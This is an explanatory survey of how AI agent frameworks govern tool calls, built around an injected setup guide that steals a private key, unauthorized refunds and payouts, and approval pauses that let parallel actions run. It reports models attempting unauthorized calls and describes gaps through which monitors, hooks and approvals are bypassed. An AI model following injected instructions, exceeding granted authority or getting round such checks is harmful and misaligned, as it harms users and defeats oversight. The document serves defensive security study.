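# Autonomous AI operating systems with layered governance: what agent frameworks implement and what they leave unverified

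## How an agent acts and where its actions can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, keeps the loop going, routes the model's requests to tools and holds the state that lasts from one step to the next. Coding agents, the best-known example, usually work with the permissions of whoever started them, so an agent that goes wrong can delete any file its user could delete and send out any password its user could read.

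Various researchers and companies have proposed building the harness like an operating system. In an ordinary computer, the kernel is the core of the operating system and controls which hardware resources each program may use. *From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agent "kernels" that schedule the work of many agents from those that govern what one agent may do. A governing kernel can enforce a rule only at a point the action passes through, so it helps to know the path an action takes.

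### One request, step by step

Suppose Alice asks a coding agent to set up a software project, and the agent finds a setup guide on the web. An attacker, Eve, has planted an instruction in the guide to install a small script that runs at every commit (every time someone saves a version of the code) and sends Alice's private key to Eve. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) introduces its monitor for coding agents with this example of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content the agent reads. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data, which is why much of the work on agent security happens outside the model.

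The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the context includes general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the permissions in force, the working directory and the user's message (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). In Alice's case, Eve's guide is added once the agent has fetched it. A filter at this point can search for known attack phrases, pass the text to a classifier or attach a label that records where the text came from. The filter has access to the whole text, but it cannot predict what the model will do next. The wording alone may also not reveal an attack, since "install this script" is a normal sentence in a setup guide.

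The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, command or web service with given arguments. For Codex's shell tool, the arguments include a command, a working directory and a time limit. Nothing has happened to Alice's computer yet, so rejecting the call now leaves nothing to undo. Many harnesses ask a second model whether the proposed command looks acceptable. This model can weigh the command against the task, which fixed rules do badly, but *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model is itself open to prompt injection and can give no formal guarantee.

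Next the harness parses the call and dispatches it to the tool. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a typical set of controls for this step in the company's kit for building agents. Developers list the tools that run automatically and the tools that never run, and choose a permission mode for the rest. They can also write hooks, small programs that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as just before a tool runs. When a rule or a hook rejects a call, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries something else, so the check has to hold against repeated attempts.

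A dispatch check examines the tool's name and arguments. These describe nearly the whole action for a payment tool that takes an amount and a recipient, but they can describe almost none of it for a shell. In Alice's case, the check receives a request to write a file and later a request to make a commit, and the theft happens inside the commit. Hempel and colleagues object that monitors at this layer cover only what the agent declares.

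When a check is missing or crashes, a fail-open design lets the action through and a fail-closed design blocks it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly fails open. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook that crashes, times out or has a mistyped path does not by default stop a tool call. Exit code 1, the Unix convention for signaling failure, generally doesn't block the call either, because the blocking code is 2. Setting the `onFailure` option to "block" makes the hook fail closed. The default is defensible for a hook that checks code style, but it can mislead a developer who relies on a hook to enforce a security policy, and the documentation warns about this.

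When the tool runs, it may start further programs, open files and connect to the network. Each of these requires a system call, a request from a program to the host operating system. A check at this level catches the commit script reading Alice's key and opening a connection, whichever program started it, but does not reveal the reason for the action. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two file writes, one resulting from sound reasoning and the other from a poisoned memory, that are identical at the system-call boundary. Coverage can also be incomplete. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that users attach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, must enforce their own guardrails.

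A command's effects reveal far more than its text, but by the time a monitor observes them, the damage may be done. Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. It applies the changes only if the policy permits every effect it observed. Kairos can also hold a doubtful effect while the agent carries on working. In the case of Eve's script, it holds the write while the agent commits against a staged copy of the files. The script runs and tries to send the key, and the policy blocks the attempt. A reviewer (a language model by default, or a human) then discards the script based on that evidence. But if the agent needs a real reply from the network before it can continue, the monitor must decide before the request goes out.

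Finally, the harness adds the tool's output to the context. Anthropic's documentation describes a hook that can replace this output before the model receives it. That keeps a leaked secret or an injected instruction away from the model, but it cannot undo what the tool did. The context also grows with every step, and when it approaches its limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. A safety rule that exists only in the opening prompt can therefore be lost in a long session, which is a good reason to put rules in code.

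Some agents also write to a memory that outlasts the session. Zou and colleagues describe how an agent might save a summary of a poisoned comment and later retrieve it as trusted background. A check can inspect each write and retrieval, but it also needs a record of where the saved summary came from, because the summary may look harmless by itself. Microsoft's specification for agent governance defines eight interception points along roughly the same route.

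### Following data between steps

Taint tracking supplies that record by labeling data with its source and carrying the label to everything derived from it. Sistla and colleagues illustrate it with three shell commands. The agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential server inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. A check that considers each command separately must treat the two uploads alike, so it either blocks the harmless report or lets the confidential inventory out.

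Tether keeps a label σ(*f*) for each file *f*, here either Public or Sensitive, and a label *T* for the agent's context. The operation ⊔ combines two labels, which with only two levels means taking the stricter one. When the agent reads a file, *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*f*). When it writes a file, σ(*f*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ *T*, because the new contents may derive from anything in the context. A direct copy passes the source file's label to the destination but does not change *T*, since the data never went through the model. After the copy the report is Sensitive, so a single rule (only Public files may leave) permits the first upload and blocks the second. Routing the inventory through several temporary files does not get around the rule, because each copy passes on the label.

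The check therefore needs to keep state. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines a monitor as a starting state and two functions. The first function takes the current state, the tool and its arguments, and returns a response and a new state. The second updates the state after each of the agent's steps. One such monitor keeps a set of permitted tools and removes some of them as soon as the agent reads untrusted content.

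Labels can indicate data flows that did not happen and miss ones that did. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the data as having flowed between them even when the script wrote something unrelated, which causes some false alarms. Hempel and colleagues concede that a monitor outside the agent cannot follow a value that the agent deliberately encodes. Their provenance checks rely on the agent not disguising the data, even when it obeys injected instructions.

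### The software in use

Zou and colleagues sort existing software into four kinds, and most products fit the scheme reasonably well. Orchestration frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI are libraries for building agents and workflows. They route tool calls, and the developer decides where to add checks. Runtimes such as AIOS and Letta provide services to running agents, mainly scheduling in AIOS and memory in Letta. Governance toolkits, the most ambitious of which is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, add approvals, audit logs and a policy engine, which applies written rules to a proposed action and returns a decision such as allow or deny. Sandboxes such as E2B restrict which files and networks a running program can reach.

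Governance toolkits mostly rely on in-process enforcement, meaning the checks run in the same program and memory as the agent they govern. This makes them easy to install, but it also lets any code running inside that program skip the checks or rewrite their rules. Zou and colleagues make this criticism while promoting a rival design, but it follows from how shared memory works.

### The reference monitor

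The US Air Force faced a version of this problem in 1972, when it wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, some of whom would write their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a running program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. It also set three requirements for the mechanism that implements the monitor.

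The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, because nobody can trust a check that the program being checked can alter. Programs must always invoke it, and Anderson included the operating system's own code in this rule. Security engineers now call this property complete mediation, meaning that no action reaches its target without passing the check. The mechanism must also be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. Anderson considered it virtually impossible to validate the operating systems of his day, which had more than 100,000 instructions.

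These requirements apply well to agents but are hard to meet. Enforcement code that runs in the same process as the agent is no longer tamper-proof once the agent can run its own code there. Complete mediation is even harder to establish because it depends on everything else in the installation. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents ARM, a separate process between the model and its MCP tools, and asserts that it meets all three requirements. The paper argues that mediation is complete because the assumed deployment has no other path to the tools. That is reasonable under the assumption, but an administrator who later gives the agent a shell with network access creates another path without changing ARM's code. Kairos encloses the whole agent in a small virtual machine, so tool calls and scripts the agent writes cross the same boundary. Even then, Hempel and colleagues have to assume that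 the channels they monitor are the only ones.

The relevant size is that of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security claims to hold. Tether's includes the host operating system's kernel, the system-call tracer, the file-system layer, the network proxy, the code that interprets the traces, and the compiler and runtime for its policy language. The policy monitor may be small, but the host kernel is far larger than the systems Anderson considered too large to verify.

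Even a perfect reference monitor would not make an agent safe, because an agent under an attacker's influence can do harm using only the permissions its user gave it. Anderson described the reference monitor as a way to contain programs and left decisions about who may do what to a separate authorisation mechanism. Hempel and colleagues make the same distinction between confinement, which ensures that every effect passes the monitor, and authorisation, which determines which effects to release.

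### Grades of evidence

Claims that a system enforces its rules rest on four quite different kinds of support.

The weakest evidence is the maker's own statement, which shows what the designers intended and what they assumed. ARM's three properties rest on this kind of evidence, as do AgentKernel's security properties, which Zou and colleagues say they have not mechanically verified.

Inspecting the code can show that a check exists, where it is and whether it can be bypassed. Zou and colleagues inspected AIOS and found that agents hosted on its server share memory with its kernel and can bypass its interface. One such path is enough to refute a claim of complete mediation, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that mediation is complete, and applies only to the version inspected.

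A test on a chosen set of cases can measure a system's interception rate, which is the share of unsafe actions it blocks, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of safe actions it blocks. Both rates are needed because a system that blocks every action also blocks every attack. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested several checks on 50 attacks in which an argument came from a trusted source but was not the one the user had authorised. A check on sources alone blocked none of the attacks. A stricter check modelled on CaMeL, an earlier defence, blocked all 50 but also rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks, a false-positive rate of 32%.

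Perfect scores on small tests deserve some caution. A check that misses 6% of attacks would still block 50 out of 50 about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes random attacks, but real attackers look for the gaps. A perfect score can also cover fewer cases than the number of attacks suggests. In a further test with a live model, Ameur and colleagues' own system blocked every corrupted call, but the 110 attacks had produced only 17 such calls to block.

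Tether blocked 100% of attacks on two coding benchmarks, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%, but these figures count only the cases its tracing could cover. Sistla and colleagues excluded attacks through databases and background services, which Tether can block at the boundary but not trace in detail, and attacks that break no system-level rule.

A proof covers every case within its model, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean, a programming language with computer-checked proofs. They proved, among other things, that reordering the policies cannot change a verdict and that a denied action leaves the security state unchanged. These theorems are about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", so they protect a real machine only if Tether correctly translates system calls into those actions. That translation has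 been tested but not proved correct.

A proof also doesn't show that the policy is the right one. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a permission checker with a proved core and tried it on a simple task: send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. The checker enforced each version of their policy as written, but the first two versions had gaps. The original required the message to be public and the recipient to be Alice, so it allowed the agent to send her any unrelated public text. They added a rule that the text must come from the tool that strips out private fields, but an attacker's document fed through that tool still got past. Another rule, about where the tool's input came from, closed the gap.

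## Orchestration frameworks: what is checked before a tool runs

Shivakumar and colleagues had a policy to correct, but developers who build an agent with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or LlamaIndex start without one. These orchestration frameworks pass the model's tool calls to ordinary functions, and by default they check little more than whether the tool exists and the arguments have the right form.

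### From tool call to running code

A developer gives the framework a list of tools. Each tool is a function with a name, a description for the model and usually a schema that lists its arguments and their types. When the model produces a tool call, the framework has to find the matching function and run it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) traces this route through the source code of several frameworks.

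In LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain, a component called ToolNode looks up the requested name in a table of registered tools. Code shared by all tools then usually checks the arguments against the schema, and a missing field or text where a number belongs produces an error. If the arguments fit, the function runs. LangChain's classic agents follow the same steps, but the components have different names. Mellafe Zuvic found no default step between validation and execution that checks the argument values against a policy. LangChain runs developers' callbacks during this process, but these are for observing the agent, and their return values cannot block a call.

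Similarly, LlamaIndex's dispatch code for multi-agent workflows checks that a tool with the requested name exists, then passes the model's arguments to the function. If there is no such tool, the framework returns a "not found" result to the model and does not treat the attempt as a security event. Before each call, CrewAI looks for hooks that the developer has registered. If there are none, according to CrewAI's *Execution Hooks*, this step is a single dictionary lookup, and the tool runs.

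Mellafe Zuvic uses the term "capability gating" for choosing which tools to put on an agent's list. This gives some protection, because an agent without a refund tool cannot request a refund through the framework. Per-call authorization is a separate decision about whether a particular call, with its specific values and user, may go ahead.

### A refund of $50 and a refund of $5,000

Suppose an online shop gives its support agent a tool called `issue_refund`, which takes a payment number and an amount. A customer reports a broken lamp that cost $50, and the model calls the tool for $50. In another conversation, the model calls it for $5,000, perhaps by mistake or because of an instruction hidden in a message. The framework runs both calls because each names a registered tool and gives a valid number as the amount, so both refunds go out.

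A developer could put a maximum amount in the schema, but a fixed schema doesn't contain the facts that determine whether a refund is right, such as who is asking, what that customer paid and what the shop has already refunded. If the model provides these facts, it supplies both the request and the evidence for approving it. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has authority and someone without that authority gets it to act on their behalf.

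Mellafe Zuvic built a checker called ScopeGate to supply the missing step. It sits between the model's call and the tool, and it uses no language model to make its decisions. Suppose the shop's policy covers `issue_refund`, lists Bob's payments and sets a ceiling of $100. ScopeGate first denies the call if the tool is not in the policy. It then checks each restricted argument against its list of allowed values, so a refund against somebody else's payment fails. Next, it requires the amount to be a finite number between 0 and 100, inclusive, so the $50 refund passes and the $5,000 refund fails. Finally, it requires an idempotency key, a unique value that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request, which must come from the application rather than the model. ScopeGate also denies the call if an error occurs at any stage.

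An early version of ScopeGate denied a call if the amount was greater than the ceiling. This let through calls with an amount of NaN ("not a number"), the value programming languages use for undefined results, because every greater-than comparison with NaN is false. Requiring the amount to lie inside the range closes that gap.

The policy must also come from somewhere the model cannot influence, or injected text that corrupts the tool call could corrupt the policy too. In the shop, the system would have to look up Bob's payments in the order database using his login, never take them from his chat messages. Mellafe Zuvic extends the rule to policies that a model drafted in advance, a requirement that is hard to meet now that coding agents write so much software.

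ScopeGate keeps no running total, so it cannot enforce a daily limit on refunds.

### Two audits of the defaults

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All of them had capability gating, but none had a default deterministic check that fails closed and examines the argument values in the model's tool call before the tool runs.

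Stripe's toolkit is the most worrying of these because it moves money. It has a list of permitted actions, and its access key can also restrict what the agent does. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not audit Stripe's remote MCP server, which may add its own checks.

Those findings come from reading code, but Mellafe Zuvic also ran a test with LangChain's real dispatch code and a simulated merchant. The test replaced the model's output with a fixed tool call to change the merchant's payout account to one the merchant had not approved. LangChain's default dispatch made the change, but with ScopeGate in the path, the same call failed and the tool never ran. A companion test reproduced the default behaviour in LlamaIndex. Mellafe Zuvic did not run an equivalent test on Stripe's toolkit.

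A dispatcher without a policy will run any well-formed call, so how much this matters depends on how often models produce unauthorized ones. In a companion benchmark of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented a harmful request as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The averages have no confidence intervals, and several of the models tested now have successors.

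ScopeGate blocked all 48 unauthorized calls in a fixed test suite. Mellafe Zuvic then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack it 40 times while receiving the reason for each denial. Of these attempts, 29 were unauthorized calls, which ScopeGate denied, nine were malformed, and two were harmless calls, which it allowed. In a simulated payment service, two cheaper models each attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate denied every one.

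That last result follows almost directly from the rule, because the list of approved accounts contained only one account, and it wasn't the attacker's. The test confirms that the code implements the rule, but it provides little evidence of how often ScopeGate would interfere with legitimate work, since the two models made only ten harmless calls between them.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined who holds which credentials when several agents work together. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for governing agents, so they have a commercial interest in finding a gap. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output and derive eight requirements for the surrounding system:

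- **R1:** Every agent's authority traces back cryptographically to a grant from a human.
- **R2:** Each delegation can narrow authority but never widen it.
- **R3:** A credential works only for the agent that received it.
- **R4:** Credentials expire quickly.
- **R5:** Keys and secrets rotate automatically.
- **R6:** Authority is revocable, and revocations promptly reach the points that enforce them.
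- **R7:** A tamper-evident log ties every privileged action to its chain of delegation.
- **R8:** Infrastructure outside the model makes the authorization decisions.

Dantuluri and Sundi consider R8 the crucial one because a hijacked model that controls access will grant it. They also define four threats: misuse of an agent's legitimate authority, theft and reuse of a credential, escalation beyond what the task needs, and compromise of a sub-agent with excessive rights.

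Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph by running a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of the model, and found that calls outside the agent's task reached the tools. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that executes tools. For MCP, they read the authorization specification. They found that the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default, and rated all three vulnerable to all four threats.

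| System | Version | Method | Study | Result for the defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 1.2.10 | Executed | Dantuluri and Sundi | None of R1–R8 |
| LangChain | Pinned commit | Executed and code read | Mellafe Zuvic | Unauthorized payout change ran |
| LlamaIndex | 0.14.23 | Executed and code read | Mellafe Zuvic | Same gap reproduced |
| LangGraph | Pinned commit | Code read | Mellafe Zuvic | No check of argument values |
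| CrewAI | 1.15.13 | Code read | Dantuluri and Sundi | None of R1–R8 |
| AutoGen | 0.7.5 | Code read | Dantuluri and Sundi | None of R1–R8 |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Two pinned commits | Code read | Mellafe Zuvic | No check of argument values |
| MCP authorization | 2026-07-28 | Specification read | Dantuluri and Sundi | R4 met, five others in part |

MCP does better because its authorization rules build on OAuth, the common web standard for giving one application limited access to another. Each token specifies the server it is for, and other servers should reject it, which partly protects against theft. Dantuluri and Sundi credit MCP with short-lived tokens (R4) and with partial coverage of the other requirements, except narrowing at each handoff (R2) and audit (R7).

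The MCP row is the weakest part of their results. They mark R1 as partly met in the table, but their text says that MCP has no record of delegation between agents. In a second table, comparing nine identity standards, they give MCP different marks for rotation, revocation and audit than in the first. A specification is also limited evidence of what people have installed. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which exposed tools without authentication.

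### How credentials reach sub-agents

Many agents delegate parts of their work to sub-agents, which need access to tools. The simplest way to provide it is to give them the parent's bearer credential, which works for anyone who holds it. Dantuluri and Sundi built a baseline system that did this and let the model decide what was permitted. It failed against all four threats, a result its design made almost certain.

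Deep Agents, LangChain's library for longer tasks, has a similar default. Developers can put API keys and database connections into the runtime context, which the library passes to every sub-agent. The keys do not enter the model's prompt unless some code puts them there. This makes it harder for the model to leak a key, but a sub-agent's tools can still act with all the rights the key carries. Deep Agents also has an optional beta mode in which a sub-agent inherits all of its parent's tools, though LangChain says developers can supply a shorter list instead.

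Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, part of the documentation for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), describes two ways for a tool to identify itself to an outside service. The first is to use the agent's own account. If that account has read-only access, the tool cannot write anything, whatever the model decides, but every user of the agent gets the same access. The second is to use the account of the person the tool is working for, which limits the agent to what that person could do alone. Google warns that the permissions people can delegate this way are often broader than the agent needs.

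Neither choice narrows permissions when one agent hands work to another. In the shop, the support agent can read Bob's orders and issue refunds up to $100. It asks a sub-agent to find out when Bob's lamp arrived. If both use the same credential, malicious instructions in a delivery note could lead the sub-agent to issue refunds, although its task requires only reading one record.

To narrow the credential, Dantuluri and Sundi put a broker between the agents and their tools. The human's original grant becomes a signed token. At the handoff, the sub-agent proves its identity, and the support agent asks the broker to exchange its token for one with narrower permissions. The new token might permit reading Bob's order for the next five minutes and work only for that sub-agent. The sub-agent's permissions must be a subset of the support agent's. On every tool call, the broker checks the token's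 signature, whether anyone has revoked it, who is presenting it and whether it covers the action. It also logs the chain of delegation. Revoking the support agent's token also disables the sub-agent's.

The broker is about 160 lines of Python. It stopped all four threats, withstood 11 attacks aimed at its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to a language model call. Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 handoffs in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with a bearer credential, but an average of 1.5 with a narrowed token.

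The figure of 1.5 is the average size of the tasks in the simulation, because the broker permits exactly what the parent delegated. Somebody still has to choose a narrow grant, since the broker stops a hijacked support agent from delegating more access than it has, but not from delegating all of it. The broker also represents an action as a tool and a resource, so it treats refunds of $50 and $5,000 against the same payment as the same action. The shop would also need a check on the amount. Dantuluri and Sundi accept that the two kinds of check complement each other.

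The broker has not yet been connected to any of the frameworks or tried with a live model, and its code has not been released. In a test where the thief could present the victim's identity along with the stolen token, the token worked. The broker is therefore only as reliable as the system that identifies the agents.

Most of the parts needed to control delegation between agents already exist. OAuth Token Exchange can record on whose behalf an agent acts, macaroons and Biscuit tokens let a holder narrow a permission before passing it on, and SPIFFE gives running programs identities with rotating keys. But Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines these at each handoff between agents. Developers would also have to stop passing the original API key to sub-agents, because a sub-agent whose tools still hold the key can bypass the broker.

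### What the frameworks leave to developers

Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system. Microsoft says this explicitly about its own software. According to its project page, Microsoft's *AutoGen* will receive no new features, and new users should start with its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft's safety guidance for that framework calls security a shared responsibility and tells developers to treat the arguments the model passes to tools as untrusted, like user input in a web service. The framework does not manage authentication for outside services, and by default it runs every tool without asking for approval.

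A good argument for this division of labour is that library developers cannot know that a particular shop caps refunds at $100, just as web framework developers cannot know who may edit which page. Microsoft gives the same reason for not limiting request rates. But a framework could block any tool with side effects until the application developer has written some rule for it, even a rule that permits everything. ScopeGate does roughly this by denying tools that its policy does not mention. The frameworks instead run tools without such a rule by default, which makes it easy to get an agent working but also to forget the check.

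All of them do let developers add one. LangChain's *ToolNode* reference page lists an optional wrapper that receives each call and a function for executing it. The wrapper can block the tool by not calling this function. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes ready-made middleware that can pause a call for human approval depending on its arguments. The shop could use it to hold refunds above $100 and let smaller ones run automatically.

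In CrewAI, a hook that runs before a tool can read the tool's name and input, the agent and the current task. It blocks the call by raising an error called `HookAborted`. According to CrewAI's *Tool Call Hooks*, the model then receives a message that a hook blocked the tool, and the run continues. CrewAI ignores every other kind of error so that one faulty hook can't crash a run, and its documentation warns that the tool call then goes ahead. If the shop's hook looks up Bob's payment and the order database does not respond, the refund goes ahead unless the developer has caught that error and raised `HookAborted` instead.

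Google's ADK separates a tool's arguments, which the model sets, from the tool context, which the developer can set. A refund tool, for example, can take the amount from the model and the limit from the context. Google also documents callbacks that compare a call's arguments with stored facts, such as the ID of the logged-in user, and plugins that apply one policy to every agent under the same runner. These checks work only if developers write them correctly. Google's example database tool has a setting meant to restrict the model to read-only queries, but the Java version inverts the condition, so the tool skips the check when the setting is on.

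Microsoft Agent Framework goes further with FIDES, an experimental taint-tracking feature for Python. Developers can declare that a tool must not run once untrusted content has entered the context, or while the context holds private data. Microsoft treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted by default, so forgetting a label makes the system stricter. For the shop, FIDES can prevent a customer's email from triggering any refund, but it does not distinguish a $50 refund from a $5,000 one. One untrusted email also marks the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer removes it, so a support agent that reads email all day would need an exception or human approval for every refund.

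A CrewAI hook can block a tool call in code regardless of the prompt, so Pan and Hou (2026) are too harsh in *Beyond Autonomy* when they describe LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen as enforcing only soft constraints written into prompts. Their own system, AgentRunner, sends every tool call through a gateway that checks the form of the arguments, the user's permissions, the part of the business affected and the risk, and looks for duplicate requests. Developers do not have to switch these checks on. Pan and Hou say that the gateway cannot be bypassed, but this assumes, as with ARM, that the agent has no other route to the tools.

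## Approval, pause and stop controls: whether they take effect

The online shop can have its agent hold every refund above $100 until a manager approves it. The manager will assume that the agent does nothing she might object to while she decides, and that clicking "reject" prevents the refund. Whether these assumptions are true depends on how the framework implements the pause, and in current frameworks both can be wrong.

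### How a pause works

A LangGraph workflow is a graph whose nodes are ordinary functions. A developer can make the workflow ask a person something by calling `interrupt()` inside a node. According to LangChain, this call raises a special exception. The runtime catches it, saves the workflow's state and passes the question to the application. It then waits, indefinitely if necessary, for the application to restart the workflow with the person's answer. `interrupt()` returns that answer and the node continues.

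When LangGraph resumes, it runs the whole node again from the beginning, so a node that emails a customer and then asks for approval will send the email twice. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the interrupt or to make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, so if a developer has wrapped the interrupt call in a general error handler, the handler catches the exception and the workflow never pauses.

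In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, developers attach an approval rule to a tool. OpenAI says the software evaluates the rule at each call and looks for a stored decision. If there is none, it pauses and returns a list of the calls that need one. An approval normally covers a single call, but the `always_approve` option extends it to every later call of that tool in the same run. For example, a manager who uses this option to approve a $50 refund also approves any later refund the tool makes in that run, even one for $5,000.

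LangChain's ready-made approval middleware acts after the model replies and before any tool runs. It groups all the calls that need approval into one request, and the person can approve, edit or reject each call. According to LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware* reference page, tools on the automatic list run immediately, without interruption.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) formally defines a pause as an operation with three inputs: the current execution state, a condition for resuming and an optional time limit. The operation suspends the agent until the condition holds or the time runs out. The definition does not mention other branches of the same workflow, so it leaves open whether they also stop.

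### Two branches and one approval

Frameworks run independent work in parallel because it is faster. In each step, LangGraph starts every branch that is ready and waits for them to finish before beginning the next step. An interrupt suspends only the branch that called it.

Suppose the shop's agent is restocking lamps. One branch asks the manager, Carol, to approve the order, and another pays the supplier a $5,000 deposit. The developer assumes that pausing the run will hold both branches. The times below are invented, but LangGraph produces the events in this order.

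| Time | Approval branch | Payment branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts | Starts |
| 5 ms | Calls `interrupt()` and stops | Prepares the payment |
| 200 ms | Waiting | The bank accepts $5,000 |
| 210 ms | Carol receives the request | Finished |
| 2 minutes | Carol rejects the order | The deposit has gone |

Carol could not have prevented this by answering faster, because the payment went out before the approval request reached her. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) calls this a sibling leak and reproduces it with a real web request to a local server. The web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the test's scripted rejection.

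Khan argues that when branches run concurrently and a pause stops only its own branch, a framework has only three options for handling a payment in another branch. It can make the payment wait for every approval in the step, which reduces parallelism. It can let the payment through without waiting. Or it can send the payment to a separate component that controls when actions are released. That component could be part of the framework, but none of the frameworks Khan tested had one.

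Whether the payment runs during the pause depends largely on its position in the workflow. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval and up to three actions. All 577 actions on other branches in the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 actions on other branches in later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch. So the simplest fix for the shop is to put the deposit after the approval, in the same branch.

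A refund that requires its own approval does wait for it. The actions that don't wait are those the developer expected another action's approval to hold. This makes the finding narrower than Khan's description, in which an operator requires approval before a refund and finds that the refund went out anyway.

### Six frameworks tested

Khan tested four requirements. An action that needs approval must not run between the pause and the decision, and a rejected action must never run. Each action must run at most once, even if the workflow resumes from a saved state. Nothing further may take effect after a caller has been told of a cancellation or timeout. The frameworks' documentation and function names imply these guarantees but do not formally state them.

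The tests used small workflows without a language model, so the results depend only on the framework. Five of the six frameworks have an approval step, and together they cover four execution models: graphs that run in steps, an event bus, message passing, and parallel tool calls within one model reply. The sixth, CrewAI, offers built-in human review only after a tool has run, although its hooks can block a call beforehand.

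| Framework | Execution model | Other branch acts during pause | Repeats work on resume | Acts after cancellation | Acts after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Graph in steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Event bus | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Message passing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Parallel tool calls | Yes | No | Yes | No |
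| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Crew of agents with roles | No approval step | Not tested | Yes | Caller waits until the action lands |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Graph in steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the six frameworks met all the requirements that applied to it. The cancellation failures in the Python frameworks occurred because Python cannot safely kill a worker thread, so a blocking tool running on one continues to the end after the framework has reported the cancellation. Python can stop an asynchronous function while it is waiting for something, and purely asynchronous tools stopped properly in the Python frameworks where Khan also tried them. In LangGraph.js, purely asynchronous tools kept running because JavaScript has no way to interrupt a promise, its object for unfinished work.

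Some results show that better designs are possible. Three frameworks record completed work and therefore don't repeat it. The OpenAI SDK rejects a timeout on a synchronous tool that it could not stop. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan tested them with a deadline set in the surrounding Python code.

Cancellation can fail in a much simpler program too. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, says a stop button should guarantee that no new tool or model request starts, open approval requests disappear, helper agents stop, and the model later receives a true account of what happened. Joshi's own desktop harness, Crewroom, fails to meet the last guarantee. When Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, the harness immediately recorded it as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to completion in all three trials. A model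 that reads this record might reasonably run the command again. Joshi also warns that if an approval request stays on screen after a stop, a late click on "Allow" can start the action. The kill switch in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit would have to meet the same guarantees.

### How often it happens

A sibling leak can occur only when a model requests several tools at once or a developer builds parallel branches. Khan ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks chosen because they tend to produce simultaneous tool requests. A consequential action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. The action ran every time a model requested the consequential tool together with a harmless one.

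That 100% rate is weak evidence about the models, because the test program always put the approval in one branch and the action in another. The runs mostly measure how often models make parallel requests, which depends heavily on the task. On τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer-service work, Khan found 71 batches of requests that included a consequential action, none of which also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 batches. On five tasks that each called for two actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Newer versions of these models may behave differently.

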